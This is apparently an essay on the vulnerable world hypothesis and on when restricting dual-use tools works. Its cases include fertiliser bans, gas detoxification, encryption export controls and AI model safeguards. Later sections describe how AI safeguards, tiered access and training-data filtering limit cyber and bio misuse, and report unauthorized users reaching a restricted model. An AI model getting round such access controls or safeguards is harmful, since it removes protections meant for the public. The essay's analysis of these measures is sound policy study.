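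Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

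Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and some glass, instead of scarce plutonium or uranium.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed physics departments, but that would have made people wonder what the secret was, and scientists abroad would have found it anyway. Nobody could have removed all the world's glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what happened would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors live under constant surveillance, with harsh punishments for owning forbidden materials.

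The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

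- **Limited preventive policing.** Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that nearly everyone opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

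Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they are more than one person in a million. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that in a large enough population somebody will do almost anything, however cruel or self-defeating, but he doesn't measure how many such people there are.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If a five-person team with some skill needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

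Some of the dangers he describes don't require an apocalyptic residual. A new technology might give states a strong reason to attack, for example if a state could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear missiles by launching first. Millions of people might together cause a disaster by each doing something slightly harmful, as they would by burning fuel if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Or scientists might overlook a danger. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged one ingredient.

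### The remedies Bostrom considers

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development because it would require ending invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for easier access to bomb material.

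Another remedy is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands. Halving their number helps only if it takes the total below the number needed, which could be anywhere in that range. If a single person is enough, almost all of them would have to change.

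Secrecy, control of materials and deterrence help in some cases, but none of them would have worked if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Global governance would also be necessary, because the fatal attack could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. Global governance could also stop states from using such weapons themselves, which surveillance of their citizens would not.

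Bostrom does not recommend building this system, all things considered. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the possibility that it is true is a reason for more surveillance and stronger global institutions, though other considerations may outweigh it.

### The danger of the surveillance itself

A surveillance system itself has dual uses, because it can find dissidents as well as people preparing an attack. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive, and how such systems help governments act against opponents before those opponents organise. The market for this technology is international, so democracies buy it too.

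Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Small yearly risks also add up when power is concentrated in a few hands. If a world government had a 1% chance each year of falling to people who would abuse it, the chance of that happening within a century would be about 63%.

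Dangerous people are also hard to identify because they are so rare. If one person in a million is dangerous, a country of ten million has ten of them. A system that caught all ten but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every dangerous one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of several cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right about public opinion, but the system would have to make a tenth as many false accusations to reach even that ratio.

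One of Bostrom's replies is that waiting could be fatal. A laboratory might publish a result, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. A later government could still switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He answers that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one designed in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

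He also suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the recordings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats with very strong guarantees that it could not be used for anything else. For instance, companies that make DNA to order might be able to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences without decrypting them. In 2026 Nielsen wrote that current understanding isn't sufficient to design surveillance that protects everyone's interests without relying on a trusted authority. Until it is, the hypothesis gives a good reason to do this research but a much weaker reason to build the Panopticon.

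### Is there evidence for a black ball?

Nobody has ever found a black ball, a cheap way to destroy humanity, so critics can fairly ask why anyone should reorganise the world because of one. Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, since it concerns every technology people might ever invent. The only way to show that a black ball exists is to find one, and no sensible person wants to try.

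The clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because no one would be left to observe the record after an extinction. But Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters that most people would survive, and no invention has caused one of those on the required scale either. The record is therefore real evidence about existing technologies, though only weak evidence about future ones.

Experts have also misjudged what is physically possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Someone who didn't know nuclear physics could reasonably doubt that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city.

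Nielsen argues that a terrible reaction could be easy to start even if none has happened by chance in the Earth's long history. His reason is that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, while someone who understands a material can search deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, yet a chemist might work out how to start one that spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, so the example shows only how such a danger could stay hidden, not that Earth has one.

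### How vulnerable is the world?

In the 2026 essay, Nielsen argues that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true, because vulnerability comes in degrees and changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, in Nielsen's view, smaller groups could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

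Vulnerability also depends on institutions. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a germ is less dangerous to people who are immune. Coyne (2018) similarly argues in *An Unfit Future* that how likely nuclear weapons are to be used depends on the military systems around them. Nielsen adds that people will never invent most possible technologies, so it matters how they choose which to pursue.

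When deciding whether to hold back an advance, asking how much it adds to the danger is more useful than asking a yes-or-no question. If each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, an advance that raises the number of such people from ten to a thousand raises the yearly risk from 0.001% to 0.1%. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected toll rises from 10,000 deaths a year to a million, which few benefits could justify. A better compiler might help the same thousand people a little, but it would not supply the germ or the means of spreading it. The possibility of catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for holding back a decisive missing step much more than the case for holding back general tools.

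### Ultimate Harm and the danger of stopping

Persson and Savulescu speculate that technology became worse overall about half a century before they wrote, because it then made possible Ultimate Harm, the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth. They explicitly deny that technology has been bad since the Stone Age.

Whether they are right depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If technology creates a 0.1% chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is eight million lives a year, about twice the average annual toll of smallpox in the twentieth century before its eradication. At 0.001%, the expected loss is 80,000 lives a year, which the lives saved by medicine and fertiliser easily outweigh. The loss is far larger if we also count the future people who would never live, and Persson and Savulescu's definition of Ultimate Harm gives us reason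 to count them.

An earlier version of their argument compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton (2010) objects that the winnings aren't small. Progress might add only a little to already comfortable lives, but the many people living with disease, disability or failing crops stand to gain a great deal.

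Persson and Savulescu had also argued that humanity's survival could be a reason to hold back even if the expected benefits were greater than the expected harms. Fenton replies that holding back can threaten survival too. Her example is climate change, which cleverer scientists might learn to reverse. She goes too far in saying that we will almost certainly not find a solution without artificially enhanced minds, since ordinary scientists have already developed low-emission energy sources. Asteroids and natural pandemics are better examples, because better behavior alone can't prevent them. If survival deserves special weight, that weight should apply to the risks of holding back as well as the risks of going ahead.

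Persson and Savulescu don't want science to stop either. They see almost no chance of undoing humanity's destructive power, and they want research into making people more moral, which will require scientific progress. A halt would leave existing nuclear weapons in place. Even if it froze the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Reducing the annual risk would take something new, such as a vaccine that works against many viruses or a disarmament treaty that inspectors can verify.

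## Does limiting one tool stop the harm?

Restricting a tool prevents harm only if people who want to do harm can't get it anyway and can't do similar damage with something else. Critics of restrictions think such people can nearly always do one or the other. Some critics also think nobody can remove the harmful uses of a general tool without ruining it for everyone.

### A computer that runs everything except malware

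In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), the writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow compares two requests to a lawmaker. The first is to do something about wheels, because bank robbers always drive away on them. The lawmaker refuses, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. The second is to ban hands-free phones in cars. People may disagree about that ban, but they all understand that a car without a hands-free phone is still a car.

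Doctorow thinks lawmakers are wrong to treat a program as a feature they can remove from a computer. An ordinary computer can run any program someone can write, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the unwanted ones. Manufacturers can only add software that spies on the computer's owner and blocks forbidden programs. Sony, for example, put hidden software on six million music CDs to prevent copying. The software also hid programs that were running on the computer, and criminals soon used it to hide malware.

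Doctorow is right about the machine, but he bases his prediction that banning particular programs will be "wholly ineffective" on the failure of copy protection. Once one expert had removed the protection from a program, everyone else could copy the result. The protection mostly hurt honest customers, who couldn't make backups. Attack software can be copied in the same way, but explosives and biological viruses can't, so the argument doesn't apply to every tool.

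Locking a device can also protect its owner. iPhones normally run only software that Apple has approved, and ordinary criminals infect them much less often than they infect PCs. But the lock doesn't stop criminals from writing malware on another computer.

### What a model can't see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as ordinary work emails often do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

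Narayanan and Kapoor think most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, such as email filters. They also think a company can judge a customer more easily from hundreds of past requests than from a single one.

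Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong no matter how anyone uses them. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to build safety into the model and sometimes into the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how common the exceptions are. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

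Later evidence partly supports each side. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) reports on a study in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered risky information out of a model's training data. This made the safeguards harder to remove, even for people who could download and alter the model, without noticeably hurting its general performance. That kind of safety belongs to the model itself, and it gives reason to doubt that people can always undo such filtering as easily as Nielsen expects them to with Evo 2. But a filtered model can still work with dangerous information that a user supplies, so filtering protects least against people who already know a lot.

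Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, which is close to the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor described. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. The public gets Fable 5, which has safeguards, and only approved cyber defenders get Mythos 5, which doesn't. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) recommends checking users in this way, because people can make up a respectable reason for a request much more easily than they can fake an institution's endorsement.

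*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI models can do, argues that developers need to combine controls on the training data, the model and the system around it, because each fails in its own way when used alone. This is good advice for a company that runs its own model, but once the company publishes the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can no longer check users or monitor what they ask.

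### Threats that aren't on the list

Governments often restrict dangerous things by listing them. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans objects that a list covers only threats officials already know about. Evans gives the example of drug company researchers who had worked for years on AI models that predict whether molecules are toxic, without thinking about misuse. When they tested the software by having it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it proposed 40,000 probably lethal ones in under six hours. Many were new, so nobody could have listed them.

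Evans argues that oversight concentrates on research that officials already consider worrying, leaving hardly any for the areas where new dangers are most likely to appear. But Evans still calls lists "essential", so the objection is only that they are incomplete.

A short list of restricted chemicals can also stop some weapons that nobody has thought of yet, if many possible weapons require the same few ingredients. Someone who has designed a new poison on a computer still needs the ingredients to make it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their ingredients, not information about them.

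### Metal detectors and hijackers

People who can no longer use one method may choose another. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for this kind of substitution among terrorists who operated across borders. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that they expected such groups to behave rather like businesses. If one type of attack became more expensive, a group would carry out more attacks of another type.

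They put quarterly counts of each type of attack from 1968 to 1988 into a statistical model that allowed each type to affect the others, then tested whether the counts changed after six government policies. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-takings rose. Stronger embassy buildings led to fewer sieges and, in the long run, more assassinations.

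CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* reports averages from a review of five studies. With tighter airport security, there were about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The combined change was not statistically significant.

The evidence isn't strong enough to show complete substitution, although it looks that way at first. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they were partly counting the same attacks. A result that isn't statistically significant is also consistent with a modest improvement or deterioration. According to Public Safety Canada, the reviewers found almost no high-quality research on any counterterrorism measure.

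Counting attacks is also a poor way to measure harm, because the kidnapping of one diplomat counts as much as the hijacking of a full airliner. Sandler told the NSF, the American government's science funding agency, that terrorists who attacked people instead of buildings may have carried out fewer attacks but caused more suffering. Metal detectors made flying safer, but we don't know whether they reduced harm overall, because terrorists still had thousands of other targets.

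### Fertiliser in Afghanistan

Ammonium nitrate, made from Haber-Bosch ammonia, is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives. In January 2010, when insurgents were using it in roadside bombs, the Afghan government banned its import, sale and use. The WTO's *Afghanistan #4 (v.2)* (2020) lists the import ban as still in force.

Bomb attacks increased despite the ban. There were 14,500 in 2012, 56% more than in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*. The war was worsening, so the ban may still have prevented some attacks, but it clearly didn't cut off the supply. In December 2012, an American general, Michael Barbero, told a Senate hearing that about 70% of the homemade explosives used against coalition troops were still made from Pakistani fertiliser. He also said that insurgents' use of a second banned chemical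 had risen for twelve months in a row (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs*, 2013). The insurgents were therefore getting round the ban by smuggling and, it seems, by switching to the other chemical.

Smuggling was easy because the fertiliser remained legal in most of Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani smugglers supplying Afghan bombmakers* (2010) reported that Pakistani officials thought a ban would cost the manufacturer too much, and that corrupt police and local officials let the smugglers through. *Counterterrorism* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, estimated that the insurgents needed only about 240 tons, less than 0.1% of what two Pakistani factories could make in a year. They could therefore have got enough even if 99.9% of the factories' full output had reached honest farmers.

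Afghan farmers said the fertiliser ban did them serious harm. One told Safi (2011), in *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers*, that he had sold 420 kilograms of dried prunes a year before the ban and harvested only 70 kilograms of plums afterwards. Another said his wheat harvest fell from 11 tons to four. A provincial official denied that the ban had any effect and suggested that pests might be to blame.

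To judge whether such a ban is worth the loss to farmers, we can use a test that Anderljung and Hazell suggest, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of honest use. The second is the percentage by which the restriction reduces misuse divided by the percentage by which it reduces honest use. If the product is greater than one, the restriction does more good than harm. The Monitor's figures imply that about 200 of the 600,000 tons made in Pakistan each year went into bombs, or one ton in 3,000. A ban that reduced both uses by the same percentage would be worthwhile only if a ton in bombs did more than 3,000 times as much harm as a ton on fields did good.

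Roadside bombs killed 868 Afghan civilians and 312 coalition soldiers in 2012, or about six people for every ton of fertiliser in the bombs, although some bombs contained other explosives and the count leaves out Afghan soldiers and the wounded. If farmers had a good alternative to those 3,000 tons, saving six lives could easily justify the loss. But the ban seems to have made the fertiliser scarcer for honest farmers than for insurgents, which is much worse than reducing both uses equally.

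### The British gas supply

The best evidence that people don't always switch comes from research on suicide. This is a different problem from misuse, but it allows a clear test of what happens when one means of causing death disappears. In the 1950s, the gas in British homes contained poisonous carbon monoxide and was involved in half of the suicides in England and Wales. To save money, suppliers changed how they made the gas, and later replaced it with natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012) gives the number of deaths, and the last column of the table is calculated from those figures.

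| Year | All suicides | Involving domestic gas | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Between 1963 and 1975, the annual number of suicides by gas fell by 2,345, while suicides by other methods rose by only 324. If that entire rise came from people switching methods, about one in seven of those who would have used gas switched. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) point out in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that total suicides fell by 35% while they kept rising in most other European countries.

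The result looks less impressive if we measure from 1958 to 1977. Suicides by other means rose by 1,275 over that period, nearly half the fall in deaths involving gas. But more than half of that rise came before 1963, when deaths involving gas had fallen by only 269, so people switching from gas can't explain most of it. Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by other means closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980.

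The evidence from Scotland is less clear. Suicides involving gas almost disappeared there too, but *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that the overall suicide rate fell by only 10%. In a later study, *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that suicides by other means had risen at the same time for unrelated reasons. They may be right, but it is hard to rule out that more people switched methods in Scotland than in England.

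Sri Lanka's withdrawal of its most toxic pesticides had a similar effect. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that suicides fell by half with no increase by other means. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found some switching to other means, but it was small compared with the fall.

Clarke and Mayhew think the fall in British suicides after household gas became less toxic shows that blocking an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts, including crimes. The comparison with suicide works better for some crimes than others. Many suicidal crises pass, so someone who gets through one may never try again, but an insurgent group can spend months finding another supplier.

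Car theft is closer to ordinary misuse. Clarke reports that when England made steering locks compulsory on new cars only, thieves moved on to older ones. Germany required the locks on all cars, and thefts fell immediately and stayed lower. Afghanistan's ban resembled the English rule, because it left the same product legal in a neighbouring country. Clarke also cites a review of 102 crime prevention studies, 68 of which found no displacement to other crimes, places or times. None found that displacement cancelled out the whole benefit.

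### Uranium and plutonium

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a lasting bottleneck. Every nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes an expensive industrial plant. International inspectors track the material at civilian sites. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, and no terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear bomb.

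Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the material is controlled and partly because many countries that could build a bomb have decided not to, often because an ally protects them. Controlling the material can stop a small group and delay a state, but it has failed to stop determined governments. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

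Strict controls on weapons-grade material also place little burden on honest users, because most nuclear power stations run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. Restricting fertiliser in Afghanistan was harder on them, because farmers needed the same fertiliser that the insurgents wanted.

### Export controls on code

Governments have tried to restrict software as well. Until the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it, as a weapon. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and people abroad were soon using it. The US government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him.

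To keep strong encryption from America's enemies, the US government required American companies to weaken the encryption they sold to foreign customers. In 1995 a French student broke the weak version in Netscape's web browser in eight days, using computers at his workplace and two universities. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000, but a lot of software still supported the weak encryption. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use it, which left ordinary internet users, including Americans, easier to attack.

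In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added systems for running "intrusion software" to its control list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But the wording also covered technology for developing intrusion software, and security researchers feared that they would need a licence to explain a newly discovered flaw to a colleague abroad. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. The US government proposed strict rules that year and dropped them after hundreds of objections. In 2017 the group exempted people who report flaws or respond to attacks.

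The exemption removed much of the burden on defenders, but it is less clear how much the controls achieve. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware with its own government's permission, and some customers used it against journalists. Still, these controls are easier to enforce than the old rules on encryption, because a spyware company has offices, contracts and customers who need technical support. A government that wants to stop a sale can find the seller, but nobody could stop PGP from spreading once it was on the internet.

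### When does a limit work?

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on a capability are justified when other measures aren't enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction mostly affects misuse. Those are good reasons to consider a restriction. These cases suggest five conditions for one to succeed:

1. The harmful project can't do without the tool, as a nuclear bomb can't do without uranium or plutonium.
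2. The tool has few suppliers, and the restriction covers nearly all of them.
3. Officials can detect it when someone makes, sells or moves the tool illegally.
4. The substitutes are much harder to use or do much less harm.
5. Honest users lose little, as British households did when their gas changed.

A simple formula combines the first four. If a restriction takes the tool away from a share *d* of harmful actors, a share *s* of those switch to a substitute, and the substitute does *r* times as much harm, total harm falls by *d* × (1 − *s* × *r*). If 80% lose the tool and half of them switch to something equally harmful, harm falls by 40%. If only 20% lose it, harm falls by 10%. If 80% lose it and half of them switch to something twice as harmful, total harm stays the same, and if more than half switch, it rises.

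The change to Britain's gas supply worked well because *d* was almost 1 and *s* was small. The Afghan ban failed mainly because *d* was low. With metal detectors, *d* was high, but terrorists had plenty of other targets.

### Four tools compared

Whether limiting a tool stops the harm depends on the same conditions in each case, but the answer differs for a programming language, ammonium nitrate, made-to-order DNA, and an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

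| Condition | Programming language | Ammonium nitrate | DNA made to order | Downloadable AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential to the harm | No | Sometimes | For some projects | Mainly for people who lack a skill |
| Few suppliers | No | Few factories, many sellers | Fairly few | Only before release |
| Detectable | No | Partly | Usually, when someone orders it | Only before release |
| Poor substitutes | No | It varies | For now | Only until a rival releases a similar model |
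| Low cost to honest users | No | If they have another fertiliser | Yes | It varies |

If a programming language's developers withdrew it, they would not stop criminals, who would use old copies or another language. Everyone else would do the same, after a lot of unnecessary work.

Whether limiting fertiliser sales prevents bombings depends on the country. The European Union bars members of the public from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate, but farmers can still buy it for their work. This rule has a better chance of stopping an amateur than the Afghan ban had of stopping insurgents, because police in the EU are more reliable, most sellers obey the law, and a lone bomber has no smuggling network.

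DNA made to order is the most promising of the four. Companies thought to have about 80% of the world's capacity have agreed to check orders for dangerous sequences, and honest customers lose very little. But a harmful customer can look for a company that doesn't check, as English thieves looked for older cars. Evans's objection to lists applies here too. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and the software's makers then improved it. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA could also make the checks less effective. Screening also doesn't stop someone who already has the germ, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did.

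An AI model's developer can filter its training data, check customers or decide not to publish the weights. Once the weights are published, the model is as hard to recall as a compiler. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking at marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024, they and their colleagues judged that open models added little risk by finding software flaws, but a substantial amount by producing sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws needs revisiting now that Mythos Preview has found thousands of them.

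The marginal risk also depends on how soon a rival will publish an equally capable model. Any delay helps only if hospitals and software companies use the time to fix their systems.

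## What can be done besides limiting the tool?

Delaying a tool gives hospitals time to repair their software, but those repairs protect patients even without a delay. Other measures also reduce harm without restricting honest users. Most of them protect the targets of attacks or act against the attackers.

### Protecting the surroundings

Anyone can buy matches, and one is enough to commit arson. In the 2026 essay, Nielsen points out that societies deal with fire through building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades rather than safeguards on matches. He puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, or nearly $1,000 per person. His source estimates the total cost of fire, including the damage, so spending on protection alone was somewhat lower.

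Since the nineteenth century, manufacturers have sold safety matches, which light only on a treated strip. These prevent accidents but don't hinder an arsonist, who has the strip too. A sprinkler works against both accidental fires and arson, and nobody has to identify the arsonist or guess what he will use. Similarly, a hospital with offline backups can restore its files after a flood or an attack with any kind of malware.

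Nielsen thinks people could protect themselves against engineered germs in a similar way. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of what San Francisco property does, with both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. So if epidemics became bad enough, rich cities could afford much cleaner indoor air. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary flu, so some of the money would be well spent even if no attack ever came.

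Most of the world can't pay San Francisco prices, though, and protection also fails when people skimp on safety. In 2017, 72 people died in a fire at London's Grenfell Tower, which builders had covered in combustible panels during a renovation. Another weakness of the comparison is that a fire doesn't adapt, while someone designing a virus could look for one that gets past the usual defences.

### A head start for defenders

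Software security has long depended on giving defenders a short head start. Anthropic explains that, by convention, people who discover a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a fix becomes available. This gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the idea to a whole AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The company offered them up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The flaws the model found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

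The head start was always going to be short. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the gap in hacking ability between the best closed models and those anyone can download at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute calls this gap "preparation time", but doesn't know whether open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement as quickly. They hadn't by July, when Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability on which the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

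A head start also depends on preventing unauthorized access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the project.

Since October, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access to approved security teams. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) explains that the first covers defensive work, the second adds authorised break-in tests, and the third is for a few organisations that test safety systems. In a trial of one model on 50 cybersecurity tasks, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for the first tier. They blocked none for the second tier, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. Safety in that tier therefore depends almost entirely on whether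 Anthropic has checked its customers properly.

Giving people a model's results is safer than giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the user only a suggested fix or an alert. The user can't ask such a product for an attack. This suits a hospital that wants its software repaired, but not a researcher who needs to explore.

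### More flaws than anyone can fix

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629 of those, about one in eight. Outside experts have to confirm most findings by hand, which limits how quickly the company can report them.

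When Anthropic skips that check, the maintainers have to do it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them by early November, and 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

It is also hard to tell how many attacks the project has prevented. By late September, attackers had exploited only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or its partners, according to The Hacker News. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or criminals may have had easier ways to break in.

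### Punishment and deterrence

Punishment has a moral advantage over restricting a tool, because it falls mainly on people who have done wrong. A fertiliser ban, by contrast, harms every farmer because a few people use fertiliser to make bombs.

Prosecuting people who misuse a tool requires a law that already covers what they did. Onel de Guzman never stood trial for the ILOVEYOU worm because the Philippines had no law against writing one. The country passed a law the month after the worm spread but couldn't apply it to him retroactively. Police also have to find the culprit. The FBI took until 2008 to identify the man it held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

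A severe sentence does little to deter criminals who expect to escape it. A 1% chance of ten years in prison averages out to about five weeks. In a 2013 review of decades of research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Many ransomware gangs are unlikely to be caught because they work from countries, such as Russia, that won't hand them over.

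Punishing a tool's maker doesn't take the tool away from people who already have it. By the time the programmers behind the Mirai malware pleaded guilty in 2017, others were already using the code they had published.

States can also deter one another by threatening to retaliate. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, probably in part because of fear of retaliation. But Nielsen notes that on at least two occasions one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. And no threat works on people who want to die, or who expect the world to end, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader did.

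### Buterin's defensive inventions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* that inventors should favour technologies that make defence easier. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.

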